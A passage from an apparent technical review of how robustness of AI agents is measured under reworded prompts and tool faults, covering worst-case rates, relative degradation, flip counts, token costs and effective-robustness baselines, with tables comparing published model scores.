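B's worst outcome of 0.336 is 46.4 points below its clean accuracy of 0.80, but only 17.6 of those points are due to the perturbations. The other 28.8 come from giving B three chances to fail, since its pass^3 on clean runs is only 0.512.

A's clean pass^3 equals its clean accuracy, so its whole fall from 0.70 to 0.50 is due to perturbation. Measured from clean pass^3, A loses slightly more than B (20 points against 17.6), although B looks more than twice as fragile as A when the fall is measured from clean accuracy.

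A worst outcome over s conditions should therefore appear next to pass^s on clean runs, estimated in the same way as pass^k with k = s. If the conditions include the clean one, as they do for A and B, it counts toward s. Mahmud and colleagues ran each unaltered task 20 times, which would be enough to estimate pass^s for any s up to 20.

The worst rate has the same problem in a milder form. An evaluator doesn't know the true success probabilities and has to take the lowest of several observed rates, which is often low partly by chance. The table gives the average estimate for different numbers of runs. The last column treats three separate sets of clean runs as if they were three conditions.

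| Runs per condition | A | B | B, three sets of clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.336 | 0.512 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With five runs per condition, B's true lead of 10 points over A shrinks to about one. With one run per condition, the worst rate equals the worst outcome. Even with 20 runs, B's clean score is eight points too low, so the worst rate also needs a clean comparison, computed from the same number of equally large sets of runs. The worst condition is less affected on a large benchmark because averaging over tasks removes most of the noise before the minimum is taken.

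### Splitting a budget between variants and repeats

An evaluator who can afford 20 perturbed runs of a task could run 20 variants once each or five variants four times each. Mahmud and colleagues work out which is better for estimating the average. Their result has the same form as Milletarì and Kundu's variance for a benchmark score, with variants in place of tasks. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's success probability from variant to variant, and let ν be the average chance variation within a variant. With R runs in total and K runs per variant, the variance of the average success rate is

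(Kσ² + ν) / R.

This grows with K unless σ² is zero, so K = 1 is the best design for estimating an average. A run on a new variant samples both kinds of variation, while a repeat on the same variant samples only one. Mahmud and colleagues accordingly used 20 variants of each task and ran each variant once.

For a fixed number of runs, repeating variants instead of adding new ones raises the standard error by an amount that depends on σ². Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time on average. The steady agent has an 80% chance on every variant, so σ² = 0 and ν = 0.16. With 20 runs, its standard error is 8.9 points however the runs are divided among variants. The selective agent succeeds on every run of 80% of the variants and fails every run of the rest, so σ² = 0.16 and ν = 0. Its standard error is 8.9 points with 20 variants run once each and 17.9 points with five variants run four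 times each.

The same two agents show why K = 1 is the wrong choice for a worst rate. If each of 20 variants gets one run, both agents' results are independent successes and failures with an 80% success rate, so no calculation on those results can tell the agents apart. Yet the steady agent's true worst rate is 0.8, while the selective agent's is 0 whenever the 20 variants include one that it cannot solve, which happens 99% of the time. With four runs on each of five variants, the selective agent scores 4/4 or 0/4 on every variant, while the steady agent almost never scores 0/4. However, there is only a 67% chance that five variants include one the selective agent cannot solve.

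If an agent succeeds with average probability μ on random variants of a task, its chance of passing s of them with one run each is μ^s, whatever the value of σ². For a single task, robust pass therefore gives no information about bad variants beyond what the average provides.

A two-stage design is a reasonable compromise. The evaluator runs many variants once, then repeats those that failed. Only the new runs count, because the variants were chosen for failing the first one. The steady agent fails about four of 20 variants in the first stage and solves those about 80% of the time in the second. The selective agent keeps failing the variants it failed at first. A variant that the agent solves 30% of the time has a 30% chance of passing the first stage, in which case it isn't repeated.

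### Quantiles and tail averages

An average can hide large losses on a few tasks. When Mahmud and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE agent, its score fell by an average of 6.7 points over 26 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bug-fixing tasks. Three of the tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the loss, and one of them fell by 50 points. The minimum score across a task's variants would expose such cases, but it depends on a single variant. Two kinds of statistic fall between the average and the minimum.

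A quantile is the result at a chosen position when the variants are ranked from worst to best. A tail average is the mean of the worst results, such as the worst fifth. Suppose a task has 20 variants and an agent's success rate is 0.9 on 17 of them, 0.6 on two and 0.1 on one. The average is 0.83, the median is 0.9 and the minimum is 0.1. The tail average over the worst four variants is 0.55.

A tail average depends much less than the minimum on how many variants the benchmark has. If the designers had written only ten of these 20 variants, half of the possible sets would not include the one at 0.1. Averaged over all sets of ten, the minimum rises from 0.10 to 0.38, while the average of the worst fifth rises only from 0.55 to 0.57.

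Rabbi and colleagues' three-of-five rule is equivalent to checking whether the median outcome is a success. The median reveals little about weak spots, as the median of 0.9 in this example shows. A low quantile is more useful, and it can exclude one faulty variant in 20. Both statistics need several runs per variant to distinguish hard variants from unlucky ones. They also need the clean comparison, because chance also lowers the worst scores in a ranking.

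### Random variants or a search for bad ones

Wang et al. and Mahmud et al. both generated their variants at random. A guided search would instead use the system's failures to decide what to change next. Wang et al. chose not to search because it takes more computation and makes it hard to keep the prompts natural. Mahmud et al. describe their random results as a lower bound on the harm that such rewrites can do, since a guided search could only find worse ones.

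A more aggressive search may also measure something other than robustness. Some of Mahmud and colleagues' rewrites add decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing words from the bug report. When a variant had too many decoys, the agents often noticed and restored the original files, so the researchers limited the number. An agent that undoes the perturbation is responding sensibly to what looks like sabotage, and its success is weak evidence of how well it copes with ordinary untidy code.

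Searches are particularly vulnerable to chance. If a search tries 20 harmless rewordings of each clean task on agent B and keeps any that fails, it will find a "bad" wording for 99% of the tasks. In fresh runs on that wording, B would still solve the task 80% of the time. The runs used to find a variant must therefore be separate from the runs used to score it.

Random variants of a task are suitable for estimating how well a system performs in ordinary use. If some people will try to make the system fail, it is better to search for wordings that cause failures, though the search does not show how often customers would run into them.

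### How far to trust a worst case

The main argument for a worst-case metric is that users word requests however they like, and an operator can't tell them to choose a better wording. An agent can have an average success rate of 95% and still always fail on one wording in twenty. If that wording is typical of a particular group, such as people writing in a second language, the agent will fail the same users every time.

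However, the minimum depends on how many variants the designers wrote. Adding variants to the benchmark would lower every agent's score even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose that 1% of customers use a wording that defeats the agent. Five random variants would include it about 5% of the time, and the designers would need about 300 variants for a 95% chance of including it. A high robust pass at s = 5 therefore shows that the agent coped with five wordings, not that it would cope with any wording.

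Like pass^k, a minimum understates reliability for customers who send a request only once. It is more relevant when one failure does serious damage, or when a process sends the same task in many forms and needs all of them to work.

The dependence on s does little harm when two agents face the same variants with the same number of runs. Even then, the comparison favours the agent with steadier results, as A's 16-point lead over B shows, unless pass^s on clean runs appears beside it. The objection is weakest for a short list of conditions chosen in advance because they occur in the agent's work, such as requests from second-language speakers or a slow payment system. The number of conditions then depends on the job rather than on how many paraphrases someone had time to write.

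## Absolute and relative loss under perturbation

Most robustness studies report average loss, which does not grow just because the designers add variants, as worst-case loss can. The usual metrics compare clean accuracy, C, with perturbed accuracy, P. For agents A and B, P is accuracy averaged over rewording and tool faults.

| Metric | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | C − P | 10 points | 15 points |
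| Relative degradation | (C − P) / C | 14.3% | 18.75% |
| Retained fraction | P / C | 0.857 | 0.8125 |
| Clamped ratio | min(P / C, 1) | 0.857 | 0.8125 |

The absolute drop is the number of extra failures per 100 requests. Relative degradation is the same loss as a share of the agent's clean successes. The retained fraction is 1 minus relative degradation, so it adds no information. The clamped ratio is the retained fraction capped at 1, so the two differ only when an agent does better on the variants than on the clean tasks.

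Two agents can compare differently on absolute and relative loss. Rewording alone lowers the success rates of A and B by 10 points each, which is 14.3% of A's clean successes and 12.5% of B's. Both metrics also omit the level of performance. B loses more than A on average by either measure, yet it completes more of the perturbed tasks (65% against 60%).

Labels often don't make clear whether a loss is absolute or relative. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a test of research agents, defines degradation as the clean score minus the perturbed score but reports it with a percent sign. Altering the data or statistics in a task lowered all eight models' task accuracy by 34 to 53 percentage points. A reader who took these figures for relative losses would understate the damage to any model with a clean score well below 100.

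### Ten models on two benchmarks

Xu and colleagues report relative degradation for ten models. Each of their 12 kinds of edit changes one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. The edit removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant, or inserts something false. In a coding task, for example, it might hide the error report or change "test before merge" to "merge before test".

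Every model used the same scaffold, with 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed ones on each benchmark. The drops in the table are the differences between the published scores.

| Model | APEX clean | APEX perturbed | Drop | Relative | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon perturbed | Drop | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 6.6 | 23.6% |
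| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 4.9 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 4.3 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 3.7 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 12.8 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 3.7 | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 19.7 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 55.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 9.6 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% |
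| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 27.6 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 22.7 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 22.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 28.1% |

On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest clean score, the seventh-highest perturbed score and the largest relative degradation. Kimi-K3 has the lowest clean score and the eighth-highest perturbed score, but the smallest relative degradation, so Xu and colleagues call it the most robust model on that benchmark. Choosing an agent by relative degradation would mean picking Kimi-K3, which scores eight points lower than Flash on the perturbed tasks.

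The average over 12 kinds of edit also does not show which edits cause the losses. For the five models scored on each kind separately, the losses on APEX-Agents come from several kinds of edit, mostly changes to the procedures and added clutter. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request causes far larger losses than any other edit. A model could improve its Toolathlon average considerably just by asking users for missing details.

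### Dividing by clean accuracy

Xu and colleagues divide the absolute drop by clean accuracy so that weak models don't look robust merely because they have less accuracy to lose. Division doesn't guarantee this. For example, Kimi-K3 has the smallest drop on APEX-Agents both before and after division, and the ten models rank in the same order on that benchmark by either measure.

On Toolathlon, dividing the absolute drop by the unperturbed score changes how the models rank. Qwen3.8-Max has the third-smallest absolute drop, 4.9 points, but the third-largest relative drop because its unperturbed score is only 12 points. Kimi-K3 has the largest absolute drop but the fifth-largest relative drop.

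Dividing by clean accuracy corrects for how many tasks a model solves without perturbation, but not for which tasks it solves. A model that solves few tasks probably solves the easy ones, and easy tasks may be harder to disturb. Kimi-K3's and Flash's losses are therefore measured on partly different tasks. One remedy is to compare two models only on tasks that both solve without perturbation. Another is to report effective robustness, which compares a model's perturbed accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy.

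Relative degradation can also improve because the clean score falls. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained code models on prompts with typos, synonyms and rewritten sentences. Relative degradation usually fell by around 4% to 6%, while clean performance usually fell by 1% to 3% compared with training on unaltered prompts.

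Suppose a model scores 60% on clean prompts and 48% on perturbed ones, a relative degradation of 20%. Training then lowers its clean accuracy to 58% and its relative degradation to 15%, so its perturbed accuracy is 58 × 0.85, or 49.3%. Relative degradation has improved by five points, but users with messy prompts get 1.3 more correct answers per 100.

### Ratios that rest on a few tasks

GLM-5.2 scored 16% on 25 Toolathlon tasks, solving four of them. That score is the denominator of its 55.6% relative degradation. If it had solved three tasks, the relative degradation would have been 40.8%, and with five it would have been 64.5%. The perturbed score adds much less uncertainty because it comes from 300 runs, so one run changes it by only a third of a point.

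(GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 is odd in this respect. One pass-or-fail result for each of 25 tasks can only produce multiples of four.)

Kimi-K3's first place on APEX-Agents is just as fragile. Its score fell by only one point, from 40 on the original tasks to 39 on the variants, while a single original task going from full credit to none would move the clean score by four points. With a clean score of 44, its relative degradation would have been 11.4%, which would have put it third. With a clean score of 36, it would have scored higher on the variants than on the originals.

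A lucky set of clean runs inflates both the absolute drop and relative degradation, so evaluators should repeat the clean tasks too. Twelve clean runs per task would match the 12 perturbed ones and raise the total per model and benchmark from 325 runs to 600. If that is too expensive, three clean runs per task would still cut the clean score's run-to-run variance by two-thirds.

The average relative loss over several models also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. The published average for Toolathlon, 26.4%, is the average drop divided by the average clean score. Averaging the ten models' relative losses instead gives 29.9%, because every model then counts equally and the three with the lowest clean scores have the highest relative losses. On APEX-Agents the two methods give 21.8% and 21.6%. A report should state which method it uses.

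Xu and colleagues use only relative degradation to compare the benchmarks because APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon scores each run as success or failure. Models lose more points on APEX-Agents than on Toolathlon (15.3 against 6.6 on average) but a larger share of their score on Toolathlon, so the choice of metric determines which benchmark shows the greater loss.

The two kinds of score are still on different scales after division. If every task has five requirements, an agent that meets all five on the clean tasks but misses one on every variant would lose 20% with partial credit (from 1.0 to 0.8) and 100% with all-or-nothing scoring (from 1 to 0). Toolathlon's larger relative loss may therefore partly reflect stricter grading.

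### How clamping turns noise into loss

Rabanser and colleagues use the clamped ratio for their robustness scores, which keeps every score between 0 and 1 so they can average it with others. The clamp discards lucky results on the variants but keeps unlucky ones, so an agent that a perturbation doesn't affect still appears to lose accuracy.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of the 26 checked airline tasks in their version of τ-bench, clean or perturbed, and is run once on the clean tasks and once on the variants. About half the time it does worse on the variants and gets a ratio below 1. Otherwise it does equally well or better, and its clamped ratio is exactly 1. The expected clamped ratio is about 0.92, an apparent loss of 8% when the true loss is zero. The unclamped ratio would average about 1.03, which is slightly too high but much closer to the true value of 1.

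With five runs per task on each side, the expected clamped ratio rises to about 0.96. Agent A, which always gets the same result on the same task, would score exactly 1 under a harmless perturbation even with a single run. The clamp therefore penalises an erratic agent for varying between runs, in a column meant to measure the effect of the perturbation. This distorts the scores most when the true losses are small. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested scored near the ceiling under tool faults and format changes, where a gap of a few hundredths between two agents could easily come from the clamp.

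Averaging several ratios clamped at 1 doesn't help, because a gain under one perturbation then can't offset a loss under another. It is better to report the unclamped ratio with its uncertainty, even when it exceeds 1.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

A drop in accuracy is a net figure, because perturbation turns some successes into failures (harmful flips) and some failures into successes (corrections). *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, expresses the drop as the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. The same identity holds for agents. The table shows the expected shares for A and B when each runs once on the clean task and once on the variant.

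| Comparison with a clean run | Success to failure | Failure to success | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| B, reworded | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| B, tool faults | 32% | 12% | 20 points |
| B, second clean run | 16% | 16% | 0 points |

Rewording lowers both agents' accuracy by 10 points, but it flips the result on 10% of A's tasks and 38% of B's. Most of B's flips come from run-to-run variation, because two clean runs of B already disagree on 32% of tasks. Flip counts therefore need a second set of clean runs for comparison. Some metrics make the problem worse by counting improvements and losses together, such as the Effect Rate in *StabilityBench* (2026), which counts every changed answer.

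How many results flip on a rerun depends heavily on the system. Chen and Qian (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, repeated runs at temperature zero on three model services and found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed result at least once. Rewording the prompts produced typical score variation 11 to 58 times larger than rerunning did. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), which automatically prepares agents for form-filling work, repeated its preparation three times, and the resulting agents submitted forms for 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid cases. An evaluator therefore has to measure rerun variation for the specific agent being tested.

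A net figure can hide changes in individual episodes. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a robot control model on 80 household episodes, then repeated them with the lighting, camera, starting position or image sharpness altered. They used the same random seed for both runs of a pair so that chance in the model's choices would not differ between them. A slight turn of the camera caused no net drop, although four successes became failures and four failures became successes. The strongest blur turned 59 successes into failures and no failures into successes.

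The two counts also provide a simple significance test. If a perturbation has no effect, flips in the two directions are equally likely, like tosses of a fair coin. A small shift in the robot's starting position caused 14 losses and 8 gains, a net drop of 7.5 points. In 22 tosses, a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so the drop could well be chance. Slight blur caused 22 losses and 7 gains, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time in 29 tosses.

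### When flips reverse a comparison

Flips can reverse the order of two agents. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves a coding agent's state partway through a task and continues from it twice, once undisturbed and once after a change such as a colleague's edit. Some of the changes revise the goal, so they are not strictly perturbations. The paper's conditional retention rate is the share of undisturbed successes that also succeed after the change. It can be lower than the ordinary retained fraction, which also counts tasks that succeed only after the change.

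| System | Undisturbed | After the change | Retained fraction | Conditional retention | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 30.2% | 47.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 38.5% | 25.1% | 23.5 points | 4.2 points |

Kimi-K3 looks slightly more robust than Astra on the retained fraction and clearly less robust on conditional retention. About a third of Kimi-K3's successes after a change came in cases where its undisturbed continuation had failed, and only the retained fraction counts these. Conditional retention can understate robustness because it counts chance failures as losses. Agent B, for example, would retain only 80% of its clean successes under a harmless change. Chance may also explain some of Kimi-K3's low conditional retention, and a second undisturbed continuation would show how much.

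Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task but failed on a variant, 20 of them from Toolathlon. In 27 of the 30, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. They did not examine flips in the other direction.

Flash solved seven clean Toolathlon tasks and failed 20 of their 84 variants. The other 64 variants make up 21.3% of 300 runs, almost exactly its published score of 21.4%, so it apparently solved no variant of any task whose clean version it had failed, much as agent A would.

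The APEX-Agents counts are harder to reconcile. Flash's 41-point drop is equivalent to losing full credit on 123 of 300 tasks, but the audit lists only ten flips. The rest of the drop would have to come from runs that lost partial credit without counting as failures. A table of gains, losses and partial losses for each model would show whether it did.

### Whether more capable models lose less

Xu and colleagues also tested whether more capable models are more robust. They compared each model's relative degradation with its family's best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The rank correlations work out to about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be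 significant at the 5% level, so the test could have detected only a strong link.

The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but there were large exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%. Rabbi and colleagues similarly found that larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones in code generation.

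The rankings on the two benchmarks were also nearly uncorrelated (about 0.05), though part of that could be noise from the small denominators. Even so, an operator has little reason to assume that a capable model, or one that was robust on someone else's tasks, will be robust on the operator's own tasks. The index scores add some uncertainty too, since they describe the strongest published setting in each model family, which may not be the one that ran the tasks.

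### Losses that appear only in cost

An agent can complete a perturbed task but need more work to do so. For Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues found that successful perturbed runs used 73% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) on average than successful clean runs. Successes per million tokens, counting the tokens used in failed runs, fell by 44%, so each success took about 79% more tokens (1/0.56 = 1.79).

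The median cost of a successful run hardly changed. The increase in the mean came from a few runs in which the agent kept looping, for example by guessing at a tool's argument format until one worked. The mean matters more to a firm that pays for every token, while a user waiting for a typical answer would notice little difference.

Rewriting a tool's description, for instance to claim that a file reader accepts only certain file types, was the most damaging edit and one of the least visible. It lowered success by 21.1 points and added about 98,000 tokens to the average successful run. A false description triggers no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to check it. Adding a tool that doesn't exist lowered success by 4.3 points and reduced average token use by about 20,000. Both groups are small, with 19 rewritten descriptions and 23 added tools, and the drops correspond to net losses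 of four tasks and one task.

The average token use of successful runs can also be misleading, because the clean and perturbed averages cover different sets of tasks. If a perturbation makes the agent fail mainly on long tasks, the remaining successes are short ones and the average falls. That might explain why the nonexistent tool seemed to save tokens. Dividing each perturbed run's token use by that of its clean counterpart avoids some of this distortion, especially if the comparison covers only tasks that the agent solved both times.

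Resource use also matters when an agent becomes more robust by doing more work. *Bench2Robust* (2026) gave agents extra help in recovering from failed tools, which raised both their pass rate and their token use, and recommends judging the two together. *When Tools Fail* (2026) measures wasted tool calls with a Recovery Cost, which is near 0 when the agent recovers with no unnecessary calls, rises as it wastes more calls, and equals 1 when it fails to recover. Two agents with the same perturbed accuracy can have very different scores, and the one with the higher score will be slower and more expensive whenever a tool breaks.

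## Whether a robustness gain is only an accuracy gain

An agent that gets better at its tasks usually does better on perturbed versions of them too. If a new model is better at booking flights, it will also book more of them from oddly worded requests, even if odd wording reduces its bookings by as much as it did the old model's. A rise in perturbed accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better robustness on its own.

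Suppose a developer changes how an agent is trained, and clean accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while perturbed accuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.72. The absolute drop stays at 8 percentage points, but relative degradation falls from 13.3% to 10%, so robustness is unchanged by the first metric and improved by the second. Neither metric accounts for how well an ordinary agent with a clean accuracy of 0.80 would do on the same variants.

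### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested image classifiers on a standard test set and on a shifted one, which has the same categories but images from a different source. Accuracy on the shifted set corresponds to an agent's perturbed accuracy. In their example, one model scores 0.80 on the standard set and 0.75 on the shifted one, and another scores 0.90 and 0.76. They want a metric that ranks the first model as more robust, although it gets slightly fewer shifted images right.

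Their method starts with many ordinary models, meaning ones that nobody trained specifically for robustness. They plot each model's shifted accuracy against its standard accuracy and fit a line through the points. This line is the baseline, and a model's effective robustness is its height above the line:

effective robustness = perturbed accuracy − β(clean accuracy),

where β(x) is the perturbed accuracy that the baseline predicts for a model with clean accuracy x. A score of zero means that the model loses as much as ordinary models of its accuracy do.

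Taori and colleagues fit the line on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). A straight line through raw accuracies can run past 100%, and it treats a rise from 50% to 51% like a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors. Converted back to accuracy, the baseline is

β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b),

where w is the slope, b is the intercept and expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) reverses the logit.

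For example, if the baseline has w = 0.9 and b = −0.3, a clean accuracy of 0.60 has a logit of 0.405, the line gives 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.3 = 0.065, and the predicted perturbed accuracy is 0.516. At a clean accuracy of 0.80, the prediction is 0.721. The developer's agent had perturbed accuracies of 0.52 before the change and 0.72 after it, both on the line, so the whole 20-point gain comes from the gain in clean accuracy.

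The table adds agents A and B and another version of the developer's agent that was trained for robustness. For A and B, perturbed accuracy is averaged over rewording and tool faults.

| Agent | Clean | Perturbed | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.516 | +0.4 points |
| After the change | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.721 | −0.1 points |
| After robustness training | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.426 | +5.4 points |
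| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.614 | −1.4 points |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.721 | −7.1 points |

B completes more perturbed tasks than A but is further below what its clean accuracy predicts.

The baseline also shows why relative degradation can mislead. For an agent that stays on this line, relative degradation falls from 14.9% at a clean accuracy of 0.50 to 9.9% at 0.80 and 3.9% at 0.95. A developer who only made an agent more accurate could therefore report steadily improving robustness.

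The robustness-trained agent in the table has the opposite problem. It is well above the baseline but solves fewer perturbed tasks than it did before training (0.48 against 0.52). Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which is a model's perturbed accuracy with an intervention minus its perturbed accuracy without it. Relative robustness is −4 points here. Unlike relative degradation, it involves no division. A useful intervention should score above zero on both effective and relative robustness.

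### What 204 image classifiers showed

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. The standard test came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models included 78 ordinary ones that set the baseline, 86 built with a robustness technique, and 30 trained on far more data than usual.

Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. On ImageNetV2, a fresh test set built to reproduce the original, the line relating the two accuracies explained essentially all of the variation (r² = 1.00). On three other shifted test sets, r² was between 0.83 and 0.95. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random fractions of the usual training images, down to one thirty-second. These models were less accurate on both the standard and shifted tests but stayed on the line.

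Most robustness techniques had little effect on natural shifts. The exceptions were mainly models with much more training data, and even their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, one model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the baseline. Of two models trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the baseline and the other was 0.23 points below it.

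Effective and relative robustness had opposite signs on a test made from video frames. The test scored a model on the worst frame in each group of nearly identical neighbours, a worst-case score like ReCode's robust pass. For variants of ResNet-50, a common classifier, adversarial training (training on images altered to cause mistakes) gave an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than ordinary models with the same starting accuracy, but the original ResNet-50 still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

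The study also gives agent evaluators reason to doubt that results on scripted perturbations predict results on real ones. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with effective robustness to deliberately adversarial changes. Two of the video-based test sets had higher correlations with corruptions (0.61 and 0.52), so the link depends on the type of shift. An agent that handles machine-written paraphrases unusually well may likewise be ordinary at handling real customers, and only a test on real requests would show whether it is.

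### Models trained on different data

A baseline can be misleading when the models were trained on different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They tested both groups on ImageNetV2, a shifted test set.

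The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ranking reversed when the clean test was made from YFCC. This happened because a model does relatively badly on a clean test that doesn't resemble its training data, so the baseline predicts a low accuracy on the shifted test, and the model beats that prediction.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to give the baseline one clean test for each kind of training data:

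β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two clean tests. They tried this on 148 models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images in ten categories) or on mixtures of the two. On one shifted version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models had appeared to have 3.91 points of effective robustness on average. With both clean tests in the baseline they had 0.56 points, and the baseline's average error fell from 2.22 points to 0.95. The correction also shrank the advantage of CLIP models, which learn from images and captions and had seemed exceptionally robust when ImageNet was the only clean test.

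Agents have the same problem, probably in a worse form, because their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data. A model trained heavily on customer-service dialogues might score very well on clean τ-bench tasks and therefore look less robust than a model that has seen few such dialogues. A second clean benchmark from another field would help show whether this has happened.

### Fitting a baseline for agents

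A baseline for agents needs many models with a wide spread of clean accuracies, all run in the same scaffold and on the same variants. The scaffold must be the same because it can improve robustness itself. If one agent's scaffold retries failed tool calls and another's doesn't, the gap between the agents under tool faults is weak evidence about the models. Each perturbation also needs its own fitted line, just as Taori and colleagues fitted one for each shifted test.

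When few models are tested, one model can substantially change a line fitted to their clean and perturbed scores. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on APEX-Agents, all with the same scaffold. A line through their published scores has a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of −0.43 on the logit scale, with an r² of 0.48. Without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the largest loss, the slope is 1.00, the intercept is −0.57 and r² is 0.80.

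| Model | Effective robustness, line through ten models | Effective robustness, line without Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +13.0 points | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +11.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Kimi-K3 | +6.0 points | +11.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.1 points | −2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −25.2 points | −33.7 points |

Removing Flash changes the winner from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Kimi-K3. Flash's poor result lowers the fitted line at high clean accuracy, which makes the other models there look more robust. Taori and colleagues used 78 models, so a single outlier would have had less effect. Kimi-K3's rank is doubtful either way, because it has the lowest clean accuracy of the ten models and no others nearby to help place the line.

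Rabanser and colleagues tested more models, 15 from three developers, with one scaffold for each benchmark. They divide perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy instead of fitting a baseline, and describe this as one of several possible ways to separate reliability from capability. Their data would support a rough fitted baseline for rewording, where models differed considerably. A baseline for tool faults or format changes would be less useful, because most models lost almost no accuracy.

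A second obstacle is the number of runs needed. Suppose an agent like B, whose results vary from run to run, has a 60% chance of success on each clean task and 52% on each variant. With five clean and five perturbed runs on each of the 26 checked airline tasks in τ-bench, the standard error of its effective robustness is 5.9 points, even if the baseline is known exactly. On the 165 tasks of GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues' other benchmark, which tests general research and file handling, the standard error is 2.4 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,600 clean runs and as many perturbed ones. Taori and colleagues found differences of only one or two points between good and ordinary image classifiers on ImageNetV2, and these agent benchmarks would miss differences that small.

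Noise in the clean scores also flattens the fitted line used as the baseline, so accurate models appear more robust than they are and inaccurate ones less robust. Repeating the clean runs reduces this error.

It is also hard to find agents developed without robustness techniques to use as a baseline. Taori and colleagues could exclude models whose developers had used such techniques, but developers of commercial models rarely disclose these details. Rabanser and colleagues note that they could not confirm whether training had targeted the qualities they measured. A baseline fitted to current commercial models may therefore already reflect a good deal of robustness training.

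The way variants are chosen can bend the line that relates standard accuracy to accuracy on the variants. ImageNet-A consists only of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point of standard accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. An agent benchmark would probably show the same pattern if its designers kept only the rewordings that one particular agent failed on.

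### Training on perturbed prompts

Researchers most need to separate accuracy from robustness when they test a technique that is supposed to improve robustness. Liu and colleagues included the right comparison in their study of code models. They tested six original models, versions trained further on unaltered prompts, and versions trained further on perturbed prompts. The table gives the averages on HumanEval.

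| Models | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Mean relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Trained further on unaltered prompts | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
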